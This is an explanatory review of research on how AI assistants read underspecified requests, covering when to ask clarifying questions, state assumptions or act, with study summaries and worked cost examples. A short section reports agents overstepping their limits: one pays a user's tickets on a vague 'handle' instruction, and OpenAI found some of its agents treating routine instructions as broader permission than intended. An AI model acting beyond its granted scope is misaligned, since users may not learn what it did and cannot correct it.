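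They first studied what people actually omit. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included something missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or a group of people, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer.

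Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil removal surgery, and the incomplete version didn't mention the surgery. Another AI model scored each report by how well it answered the complete question.

Without the operation, an agent called DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed all three kinds of detail at once. The last column compares the average score with the one for complete questions. All figures are percentages:

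| Agent | Test | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 | 35.5 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 25.8 |
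| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 60.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 | 52.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

Only GPT-5.4 produced clarifying questions with any regularity, and it did so more often when more detail was missing. On ResearchQA, it produced them in 2 percent of cases when the question lacked only its scope, 10 percent when the technical terms were vague, and 18 percent when all three kinds of detail were missing.

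The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so the failure is hard for a user to spot. Someone who checked the sources in the report on tranexamic acid might find nothing wrong with them, although the report was largely about the wrong patients.

Much of the fall in scores was unavoidable, because nobody could guess from the incomplete question that the user meant tonsil operations. A careful human researcher would also have lost marks. The avoidable mistake was writing the report without asking which patients mattered or saying which ones it covered.

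Even the figures for "no awareness" may make the agents look worse than they were, because some of the incomplete questions were sensible as written. One originally asked how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. The question was still clear without the words "moderate-to-severe", and DR Tulu got full marks for both versions. Asking about severity would have wasted the user's time.

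The agents may also have had little reason to ask for clarification. The public version of DR Tulu can't hold a conversation, so a user has to submit a new question each time. OpenAI tells its models to go ahead despite some ambiguity when a program will use the output. Assistants in an ordinary chat may ask more often. Wen and colleagues did not test commercial research products that hide their intermediate steps.

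Stating an assumption did not seem to protect the quality of the report. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further when the agent had stated an assumption than when it had shown no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would explain the difference even if the assumption itself did no harm. A stated assumption also lets the user see what to correct, a benefit that the score for a single report can't reflect.

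### Doing more than the user asked

When an agent can send emails or spend money, reading too much into a request can do more harm than an unwanted edit to a letter. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests. The agent pays the user's overdue tickets, but the user might have wanted to pay them, dispute them or just know about them.

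She and colleagues call this interpretation-level misalignment, which means acting on one reading of a request when the request and its context leave several open. They distinguish it from choosing the wrong tool, as when a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends Daniel $30, and from choosing the right tool but filling in the wrong details. In those two cases the agent has contradicted the request or invented something, whereas its action in the case of the tickets fits the words of the request.

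A literal reader would not have avoided the mistake, because "handle" doesn't name an action, and the agent has to decide what it means before acting. She and her colleagues think the agent should show the user the pending requests and ask what to do with each.

Their standard is strict, however. An action is aligned only if no other interpretation fits the context, and almost every request has more than one. "Fix the spelling" doesn't specify British or American spelling, but the rest of the letter will usually settle that, and many tenants wouldn't care. An agent should worry about interpretations that would matter to the user, particularly if it can't reverse the action.

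OpenAI wants the assistant and the user to agree on limits before the work starts. Before booking a business trip, for example, the assistant should confirm the dates, the budget and what it may reserve. It must then stay within those limits, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against asking for approval too often, since people may get used to saying yes without reading.

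Agents don't always respect such limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as giving broader permission than anyone intended. This is more serious than an unwanted edit because the user may have no finished text to check and may not learn what the agent did.

### Do assistants expect too much of users?

An assistant overestimates how carefully a user wrote their instructions if it assumes that they meant every word and left out nothing important. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should avoid the first assumption. It should consider that a user may have forgotten a "not", contradicted themselves or pasted in text without reading it carefully, and it should check before doing anything with serious consequences. If a user writes "fix the spelling and do change the numbers", they probably left out a "not".

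The second assumption is harder to avoid because it is often correct. A level-2 reader of the question about tranexamic acid would reason that someone interested in tonsil operations would have mentioned them. This reasoning works for a surgeon who knows that the answer depends on the operation, but not for a junior researcher who doesn't know that yet. The first drafts that Wen and colleagues collected suggest that people often discover what they should have said only after they see an answer.

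The agents in that study behaved as if the missing details didn't matter, but this doesn't prove that they had reasoned about the user this way. Wen and colleagues traced where the words in the agents' searches came from. When questions were incomplete, fewer of the words came from the user, and more appeared in neither the question nor the documents the agents had found. Those words probably came from the models' training.

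That looks more like filling a gap with whatever is typical than drawing a conclusion from the user's silence. In RSA terms, the agents would be relying on the prior. OpenAI recommends a prior of this kind when it tells its models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This avoids many trivial questions, but a tenant with good reason to send a harsh letter is more likely to get an unwanted suggestion about tone than one who writes the way most people do.

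## Can an assistant tell what kind of reading a user expects?

An assistant can make a rough guess about how literally a user expects it to read instructions, but a single request is weak evidence because users with opposite expectations may write equally short or equally detailed requests. Their reactions to earlier replies are better evidence, though an assistant that acts on a wrong guess can lead a user to write in ways that seem to confirm it. Users can also learn how an assistant reads if it behaves consistently.

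### How people adjust to a speaker

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, tested whether listeners infer less from a speaker they consider less able to reason. They used problems like the simple ones in Franke and Degen's experiment. For example, a listener might see a red square, a red triangle and an object of another colour, and get the message "red". The listener knows that senders had a picture for "triangle" but none for "square". The square is the better choice, because a sender who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle".

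Listeners divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the one the sender meant. In the first experiment, with 79 people, listeners gave the square an average of 70.8 points if they believed the sender was an adult and 57.3 if they believed it was a four-year-old. A score of 50 would mean listeners considered the two red objects equally likely.

The cover story in that experiment had the children sending messages to an alien, which might have affected the result. A second experiment, with 160 people, replaced the alien with a photograph of a child, and the averages were 70.7 and 62.2. Another version, which only mentioned that the senders were four years old, showed no clear effect. So knowing a fact about a speaker may not be enough to change how people interpret the speaker's words.

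Even with an adult sender, about four in ten listeners said they had guessed, so they had made no inference that a child sender could weaken. In the second experiment, listeners who explained the inference correctly gave the square 85 points when the sender was an adult and 76 when the sender was a child.

Mayn and colleagues describe the adjustment with a weight, λ, which is how strongly the listener believes that the speaker picks the best message and not just any true one. A speaker who means the square has to send "red". A speaker who means the triangle sends "red" only when choosing at random, and then only half the time, which gives a probability of (1 − λ)/2. If both objects are equally likely at the start,

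P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ)

If λ is 1, the listener is certain that the sender means the square. If λ is 0, the probability of the square is still two-thirds, because random senders use "red" twice as often for the square as for the triangle. The averages for the child are below two-thirds, the lowest value this formula allows.

Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, studied this gap by removing any doubt about the speaker. They told people that the sender was a simple program that picked any true message at random, and had them practise picking messages the same way. The analysis covered 79 people. In each group and each half of the experiment, at least 65 percent divided their points evenly between the two possible objects. No more than three people in any group came close to giving two-thirds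 of their points to one object.

Training didn't help. One group had to tick every message that was true of each object before assigning points. They did this with 95 percent accuracy and still mostly gave the two objects equal points, so they knew the alternatives but didn't use them.

An even split could be correct if participants assumed that an object with two possible messages came up twice as often as an object with one, because the two effects would then cancel out. Participants weren't told how often the program had to describe each object. The researchers doubt that many people assumed something so complicated, which seems right.

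People seem to adjust to a speaker by asking what the speaker was trying to do. When the speaker isn't trying to do anything, most people don't consider how often speakers use those words to mean one thing or another, but an assistant can. If users who want a wider edit rarely type "correct the spelling", those words are evidence of a narrow request, even from someone who typed the first thing that came to mind.

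These experiments also gave listeners a description of the speaker, whereas an assistant often has no description of the user. But people can learn from a speaker's behaviour too. Mayn, Loy and Demberg cite experiments in which listeners heard a speaker repeatedly use adjectives such as "tall" when there was nothing to contrast. With enough exposure, the listeners stopped assuming that the speaker's adjectives marked a contrast.

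### Estimating depth from what people do

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate depth of reasoning from choices alone. They treat the number of rounds of reasoning a person uses as a hidden "budget", and estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a method of reasoning that works in rounds and can stop after any of them. For conversation, they use the RSA model.
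2. For each number of rounds, calculate how likely someone who stops there is to make each choice.
3. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to budgets that are more common in the group.
4. Adjust the weights and the model's other settings until the choices people really made become as likely as possible.

Steps 2 and 3 come to

P(choice | goal) = Σ P(b) × P(choice | goal, b)

where b is the number of rounds and Σ means adding up over all of them. This takes little extra computing, because calculating five rounds produces the results for the first four on the way.

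The random-error model, the usual alternative to the budget model, assumes that people know the best choice and depart from it at random. It doesn't fit someone who walks to the best exit of a maze when the route is simple but settles for a worse exit when the route is hard to work out. In a simulated maze, the budget model predicted 44 percent of moves and the random-error model 20 percent. But the simulated walkers followed the budget model's own rules, so this mainly shows that the method can recover a budget when one exists.

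The evidence from people comes from nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker described one of three colours in their own words. Jacob and colleagues grouped the pairs of players by how often they won. The wording of the weakest pairs fitted speakers who did not think about the listener, while the stronger pairs seemed to be a mixture of speakers who did and speakers who did not. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, signs of reasoning about the listener appeared only where the colours were hardest to tell apart. So on an easy task, writers who can reason about their reader may appear not to.

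Estimating the budget hardly helped to identify the colour. The budget model was right 84.0 percent of the time when players were grouped by skill, compared with 83.9 percent for the random-error model. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7 percent against 83.5. A purely literal model scored 83.3 percent. It received all three colours as input, so it could learn from examples what people call "blue" in a particular setting without reasoning about why they chose the word. A model can predict people's words better and still infer their goals worse, so a better model of wording might not have helped either.

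Those estimates describe groups of players, whereas an assistant has to judge one user. Mu and colleagues built an agent that learns about a single partner as they play. It keeps three imaginary partners, which reason zero, one or two steps, and compares their predictions with what the real partner does. In one version, each wrong prediction cuts an imaginary partner's weight to 37 percent of its previous value. If the one-step partner predicts every move correctly and the other two predict none, its share of the total weight rises from 33 percent to 58 percent after one move and 91 percent after three.

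In the game where partners score by choosing different options, these agents averaged between 70 and 75 points out of 75 with partners of any fixed depth. But an agent can learn about a partner's depth only from moves that vary with depth. In a cooking game, it learned nothing until the fifth step, when both cooks headed for the same pot. An assistant would likewise learn little about a user's depth from a request to fix the spelling in a shopping list, because nearly anyone who wanted that would use those words.

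### Training listeners for different speakers

Estimating a user's depth is useful only if the assistant can adjust its reading to match. Naszádi and colleagues tested this with neural networks that learned the words for six colours and five shapes by guessing which picture a speaker meant. The speakers could use one or two words. When there were four other pictures, level-1 speakers averaged 1.24 words and level-3 speakers averaged 1.09.

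The researchers first took a network that had learned as a literal listener and tested it with and without an added step of reasoning about the speaker. They then trained separate networks with each kind of speaker and tested them all with level-1 speakers. For a level-2 listener, training included the reasoning about the speaker, so an error led the network to adjust its word meanings in light of why the speaker might have chosen that word. The figures are percentages of correct guesses:

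| Listener | Already trained, hears level 1 | Already trained, hears level 3 | Learned from level 1 | Learned from level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (level 0) | 85.5 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
| Level 2 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

Listeners reading at level 2 did no worse with the more explicit speakers and slightly better with the terser ones. The speaker made a larger difference. Both listeners did about 5 points better with level-1 speakers, because the listeners hadn't learned the words perfectly and a second word gave them another clue.

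Matching the listener to the speaker mattered more during learning. Literal listeners that had learned from level-1 speakers did as well as level-2 listeners that had learned from level-3 speakers. Literal listeners did poorly when they learned from level-3 speakers, whose choice of words depended on reasoning that these listeners did not account for.

The only real mismatch here is between a literal listener and a level-3 speaker, which leads to under-reading. The study had no level-4 listener, so it could not measure the harm from over-reading.

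### What one careful request can tell

Suppose a user writes, "Correct only the spelling in this letter. Keep my wording and tone exactly as they are." The assistant starts out believing that half of its users are level-1 writers, who expect a literal reader, and half are level-3 writers, who expect it to pick up hints. Suppose also that 30 percent of level-1 writers would set limits like these, but only 10 percent of level-3 writers would. Bayes' rule then gives

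P(level 1 | limits) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

The careful wording raises the probability that the user is a literal-minded, level-1 writer from 50 to 75 percent. These figures are invented, but they show what the assistant would need to know. If only 20 percent of its users were level-1 writers, the same request would raise the probability to just 43 percent.

The estimate doesn't affect this letter, since the user has already ruled out a change of tone. It might matter the next day, when the same user types "fix this letter to my landlord". The level-4 reader in the earlier example updated in the opposite direction, taking a warning about the numbers as permission to change everything else.

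The assistant can easily be too confident. Suppose that 20 percent of each kind of user paste in someone else's prompt that already contains strict limits. Such limits then appear in 44 percent of prompts from level-1 writers and 28 percent of prompts from level-3 writers, so seeing them raises the probability of a level-1 writer to only 61 percent.

An assistant can make a similar error by counting one clue twice. The request is long because it contains the limits, so its length adds little evidence. An assistant that treats the length as a separate clue, also three times as likely from a level-1 writer, would wrongly arrive at 90 percent.

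### Cues with several causes

Most of the cues an assistant could use have at least two plausible explanations:

| Cue | The user may expect a particular reading | The cue may have another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Long, detailed request | They think the assistant will add nothing | The job is complicated |
| Explicit limits | They want those words followed exactly | An earlier assistant changed too much |
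| Fragment | They trust the assistant to fill in the rest | They expect it to need only keywords |
| Correction | They expected a different reading | They changed their mind on seeing the result |
| Similar past requests | They usually want the same treatment | This task has different stakes |

Fragmentary prompts are especially hard to interpret. ChatGPT users left more unsaid in 2025 than in 2023, but their prompts don't show why. Mayn, Loy and Demberg cite an experiment in which people describing things to a computer considered its point of view less when it was a modern computer than when it was an older one. That suggests people make less effort when they think the listener is capable. But a short request can also come from someone who doubts that the assistant could follow a longer one.

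Corrections are more informative because the user has compared a result with what they wanted. "You changed too much" is fairly direct evidence of over-reading. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 35,000 expectations that users revealed only in later messages, such as follow-up questions and complaints. They tested whether six models could predict these expectations from the first message. The best model predicted only about 40 percent, even though it had ten guesses per conversation and there were only about three expectations to find on average.

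The models were GPT-4o and five much smaller ones, so current assistants would probably do better. No model could score 100 percent, though, because some users must have discovered what they wanted only after seeing an answer. Li and colleagues also selected only conversations in which the user asked for something more, so their results don't show how often a first guess fails. The results are still a reason to learn from corrections, but an assistant shouldn't treat silence as approval, since users often don't notice that it missed a hint.

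A user's past requests are most helpful for judging what kind of reading they expect when the tasks are similar. The experiments with games gave little reason to treat a person's depth of reasoning as a fixed trait, and the same person may want a contract left almost untouched but a birthday message completely rewritten.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) supports this caution with evidence about cues in assistants' answers. In technical exchanges, users often ask the assistant to check or clarify an answer that expresses uncertainty. When users are looking for information, their challenges are more closely associated with refusals and visible reasoning. The study recommends relying on what the user asks for over any general assumption about what a cue does. That advice seems at least as sound for cues in users' requests.

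### How a wrong guess can last

Suppose a user mentions the landlord to hint at the tone they want, and the assistant misses the hint. The user tries again with "soften the second paragraph and leave the rest alone". An assistant that treats explicit limits as a sign of a level-1 writer becomes more confident that this user wants a literal reading, although the user set those limits only because the hint failed.

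If this happens three times, and the assistant triples the odds each time, the probability it assigns to the user being a level-1 writer rises from 50 to 96 percent. The assistant then looks for hints even less, and the user stops giving them. The assistant's record of the user now looks very consistent, but it mostly reflects how the user adapted to the assistant.

The assistant would do better to consider what it did just before each request. Almost anyone would be more explicit after a hint failed, so the reworded request is weak evidence of what kind of writer the user is. A clear instruction in the current request should also override the assistant's guess, so a user who asks for a free rewrite gets one even after years of narrow requests.

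### Helping users learn how an assistant reads

When the user and the assistant adapt to each other at the same time, they may repeatedly fail to coordinate. Mu and colleagues paired two of their adaptive agents in a game where partners have to choose different options. When both agents always relied on the imaginary partner with the best record so far, they scored 0. A version that sometimes acted on a less likely guess averaged 68 or 64, depending on how much of the game it kept in memory. With partners that didn't adapt, always relying on the best record had worked slightly better.

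Suppose an assistant softens a letter when the user wanted only the spelling corrected. The next day, the user adds strict limits, but the assistant has already become more literal. The user notices this and goes back to hints, just as the assistant starts looking for them less. If the assistant had kept reading instructions the same way, the user could have learned what to expect. This is an extrapolation from agents that chose simultaneously and couldn't talk, but it is a reason for an assistant not to change its defaults after every message.

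An assistant can also explain what it can do. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had people order food from a robot waiter three times, and analysed results from 113 of them. One version of the robot explained its abilities and limits in advance. Another explained what it had understood and expected whenever it noticed a problem, and a third only apologised and carried on.

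After the first order, people who had heard the advance explanation enjoyed the conversation more than those whose robot only apologised (3.9 versus 3.3 out of 5) and were more willing to use the robot again (4.0 versus 3.5). The two groups didn't clearly differ in how easy they found the robot to use or how much they trusted its performance. Explaining only after problems brought no clear benefit over apologising, perhaps because this robot often misunderstood people and couldn't explain a problem it hadn't detected.

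People who heard the advance explanation also said more, using 4.6 words per turn in the first conversation, compared with 3.9 for people whose robot only apologised. Over the whole experiment, fewer of their turns were single words (8 versus 11 percent). Reimann and colleagues take this as a sign that people were confident the robot could handle ordinary conversation. If so, a one-word request sometimes reflects low expectations rather than trust that the robot will fill in the rest. But the robot that gave the explanation also talked more at the start, which may have encouraged longer replies.

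The researchers didn't test whether people became better at predicting what the robot would understand. Someone can enjoy a conversation more and speak more freely while still predicting this wrongly. The robot also explained its general abilities and its trouble with speech, whereas a user who wants help with a letter needs to know whether the assistant will change the tone without being asked.

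Users and assistants also pick up each other's wording, and it would be easy to mistake this for a growing understanding. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The measure is how much more often one side uses a word, or a type of word, when the other side has just used it:

convergence = P(reply has the word | previous message had it) − P(reply has the word)

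In English, ChatGPT's convergence score for common nouns was 0.44, compared with 0.14 for its users and between 0.10 and 0.13 for people talking to other people. ChatGPT also converged more than its users on small words such as pronouns and articles, and the same imbalance appeared in all eight languages. Part of the gap for nouns may arise because ChatGPT's messages are longer and have more room to repeat what the user said.

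Blevins concludes that people adapt their wording to ChatGPT about as much as they do to another person. Researchers in an earlier study had found that people adapted differently to bots, and attributed this to their bots often being incoherent. Blevins's data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the adaptation did not consistently rise or fall as conversations went on.

The study measures words, not what the user and the assistant expect of each other. A user may repeat an assistant's vocabulary out of habit, without thinking about how it interprets instructions. An assistant can also mislead the user by repeating the user's words. If it returns the letter with "Here is the corrected letter to your landlord", the user may think it acted on the hint, even if it changed only the spelling.

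## When should an assistant ask, state its assumption or simply act?

An assistant should ask when the answer could change what it does and a mistake would cause more trouble than the question. When the user can easily correct a mistake, acting and stating the assumption is often better. In tests, current models can usually detect that information is missing when instructed to look for it, but they underestimate how much is missing. People check an assistant's work less carefully after answering its questions, and some users can't answer because they haven't yet decided what they want.

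### What a question is worth

The value of information is what an assistant can expect to gain by acting after an answer instead of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it in two steps:

V(beliefs) = the highest total, over all possible actions, of Σ P(intent) × U(intent, action)

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(beliefs now)

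Here is what the terms mean:

- An intent is something the user might want, and P(intent) is how likely the assistant thinks it is.
- U(intent, action) is how good an action would be for a user with that intent.
- V(beliefs) is what the assistant can expect from its best action, given what it believes.
- P(answer) is how likely the user is to give a particular answer. The assistant works out what it would do after each possible answer and averages the results.
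- V(beliefs now) is what the assistant can expect if it acts without asking.

The assistant compares this value with c, the time and effort the user needs to read and answer the question. If the best question it can think of is worth more than c, the assistant asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

### The landlord letter with costs

Suppose p is the probability that someone who types "fix the spelling in this letter to my landlord" wants only the spelling corrected. The others also want the letter rewritten in a gentler tone. Suppose too that an unwanted rewrite causes the user 5 units of trouble, a missing rewrite causes 2 and a question causes 1. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the idea that undoing a rewrite is more trouble than asking for one.

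If the assistant can only rewrite, ask or correct the spelling, it should rewrite when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and correct only the spelling when p is above 0.5. At 0.4, for example, the best action without asking is to correct only the spelling, with an expected loss of 1.2. The user's answer would remove that loss, and asking adds a loss of 1, so asking is slightly better.

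The assistant could also correct the spelling and offer to soften the tone. Suppose the offer costs 0.3 to read, plus 1 if the user did want the rewrite and has to ask for it. These are the expected costs of all four options:

| Option | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 5p | **0.50** | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
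| Correct the spelling and offer the rest | 0.3 + (1 − p) | 1.20 | 1.05 | **0.90** | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| Correct only the spelling | 2(1 − p) | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | **0.40** |

The offer is best when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, so asking is best only when p is between 0.2 and 0.3. The offer achieves much of what a question would without delaying the letter.

These ranges depend heavily on the costs. If the question cost 0.5 instead of 1, asking would be best from 0.1 to 0.75, and the offer would never be best. A developer using the formula would have to find out how much users mind being asked.

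A question can reduce uncertainty and still be useless if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. Suppose p is 0.85, and the assistant considers asking whether the letter is important. A yes would lower p to 0.8 and a no would raise it to 0.9, but the assistant would correct only the spelling either way.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared an assistant that estimates the value of each clarifying question with others that ask to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions from simulated users, the others were about as accurate with GPT-5.4 mini but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds the same idea into a test for AI agents. It scores each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan could be without it, and includes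 some facts that make no difference to the plan.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Let a be the cost of an unwanted rewrite and b the cost of a missing one. Asking is then better than either rewriting or correcting only the spelling when

c / a < p < 1 − c / b

As mistakes become more expensive, this range widens. The table shows what happens to the letter if the assistant can do more than return a draft:

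| What the assistant does with the letter | Cost of unwanted / missing rewrite | Rewrite | Ask | Correct and offer | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns it in the chat | 5 / 2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| Saves it over the only copy | 50 / 2 | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| Sends it to the landlord | 50 / 20 | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.95 | never | above 0.95 |

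When the assistant saves over the only copy, it needs to be much surer before it rewrites anything, so it asks in many cases where it would otherwise have rewritten the text. The ranges of confidence in which it corrects only the spelling, with or without an offer to soften the tone, stay the same because the user can still ask for a gentler tone later.

The narrow reading is also risky if the assistant is going to send the letter. The tenant could lose the lease over a harsh letter with perfect spelling, and offering to soften it is useless once the landlord has it. Even an assistant that is 90 percent sure the user wanted only the spelling corrected should ask before sending. It could show the user the finished letter and ask whether to send it, which would also let the user catch mistakes neither of them had thought of.

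A simple rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 95 percent sure" doesn't account for this difference. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point, and on a medical version in which the right diagnosis earned 10. An assistant that is 90 percent sure in both cases can gain at most 0.1 points from more questions about the animal, but up to 1 point from more questions about the illness. Across these games and two other tasks, on shopping and travel, their method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they hand-tuned only the alternatives.

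### When the user can correct it

If a mistake is easy to correct, the assistant can learn what the user wants by acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on their factual questions, with and without letting a simulated user correct the assistant's answer. When corrections were possible, their assistant asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they compared.

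But their simulated users corrected any answer that missed the point, while real users often don't notice when one does. A change that takes ten seconds to undo can still do a lot of harm if the tenant posts the letter without rereading it. This is a good reason for an assistant to state its assumptions.

Suppose the assistant rewrites the letter and adds, "I also softened the second paragraph. Your original is below." Reading the note adds 0.3 to the expected cost, but the note lowers the cost of an unwanted rewrite from 5 to 2. The expected cost is therefore 0.3 + 2p, and this option is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.33. Above that, the assistant should correct the spelling and offer the rest. Asking first is then never the best option, but it is close when p is a third, where it has a cost of 1 compared with 0.97 for rewriting with a note.

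Stating an assumption works less well when the user can't judge whether it's correct. If a tenant asks whether they can withhold rent and the assistant writes, "I assumed your lease has no clause about this," the tenant may not know whether that is true. The assistant would do better to ask to see the lease.

### How it feels when a robot checks

How much a question burdens the user also depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues studied this by having 32 people each give a robot spoken instructions in two pretend jobs, stocking a grocery shelf and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient. For half of the people, the robot confirmed its understanding before acting, and for the other half it simply acted. Within each group, it understood half of the people correctly and misunderstood the rest in plausible ways, such as treating "Can you ...?" as a question about its abilities.

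People found the robot took the least effort to use when it acted correctly without checking. When it did the wrong thing without checking, they had to notice the mistake, work out its cause and rephrase the request. One person began checking the robot's understanding, asking whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was before telling it to fetch any.

People welcomed confirmation more when a mistake would have been serious. In the grocery task, people often found it tiring, and one wanted to "press a skip button." In the medical task, some appreciated it even when the robot had understood them correctly. A few also said that hearing a vague request restated in precise terms helped them see what they had asked for. High stakes may therefore favour asking, both because a mistake would do more harm and because people find the question less annoying.

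This is only suggestive, because each group had only eight people. The ratings clearly show that people felt the robot understood them better when it was right, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of stakes. Several estimates for people's own effort have the same implausibly small margin of error, so the statistical model probably did not fit properly. The findings about stakes rest mostly on interviews, in which some people judged a kind of robot they had only heard described. Six people also said the stakes hadn't affected them because they knew the task was a simulation.

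### Training an assistant to ask better questions

To estimate what a question is worth, an assistant has to predict which missing details matter before it knows what they are. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for people who want an image. The training worked as follows:

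1. Take a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details.
2. Hide between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important details more often, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.
3. Let the assistant question a simulated user, which has the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about.
4. Have the assistant write a final description, and use another model to check which hidden details it contains.

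The reward was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered:

reward = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above average. An attempt that recovered six of eight missing details earned a reward of 0.75. If the average was 0.60, that attempt scored 0.15 above it. Most attempts included the details that were easy to guess, so the assistant gained little by asking about them.

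Some simulated users answered every question, while others could lose patience. If the assistant had B questions, an impatient user had a (b / B)^1.5 chance of answering no more than b of them. With ten questions, about 35 percent of these users would answer five or fewer.

Training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from patient users from 28 percent to 78 percent. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent with or without training, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. Practising with impatient users had no clear benefit, even when the assistant later faced impatient users. The version that had practised with impatient users recovered 66 percent of the details from them, and the version that had practised with patient users recovered 69 percent.

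Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, one whose plan they had published in advance, with 76 people and 456 sessions. In each session, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both the trained and the untrained assistant. These are the averages per session:

| | Untrained | Trained |
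|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the image came to the original after the questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People got a better image in less time with the trained assistant, although they had to read and write more. The improvement was small, and Pranav M R and colleagues did not establish whether people were more satisfied with the result.

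The study is better evidence about what to ask than about when to ask. Both assistants asked a question at every turn until the person stopped them. When the simulations let the trained assistants decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. Their training reward also didn't penalize asking and counted every detail equally, so an assistant trained this way on letters would get as much credit for learning the date format as for learning that the tenant wants to renew the lease.

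### Do models know what is missing?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, more directly tested the decision to stop asking. They created 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, they knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer, so they could tell whether a model had asked for enough, even if it then guessed correctly.

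The number of facts a model needs can depend on the correct answer. Suppose a model is given only the fact that an animal swims, and the possibilities are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. If the animal has gills, that fact is enough to identify the shark. But to identify the turtle, the model needs the facts that the animal has no gills, lays eggs and has no feathers.

On the logic problems, models almost never said an incomplete problem was complete, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model chose the right pair of facts more than 40 percent of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had the facts, so the difficulty was in asking for them.

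An irrelevant first question did little harm if the model followed it with a useful one. For 12 of the 14 models, attempts that began this way gathered enough information almost as often as those that began well, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points. In the medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers even when they eventually collected every fact. A doctor, for example, needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination.

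These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that research agents usually ignored gaps in a question. Huang and colleagues' test asked models how many facts were missing, which told them to look for a gap. An assistant helping with a letter has to think of looking for one itself. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

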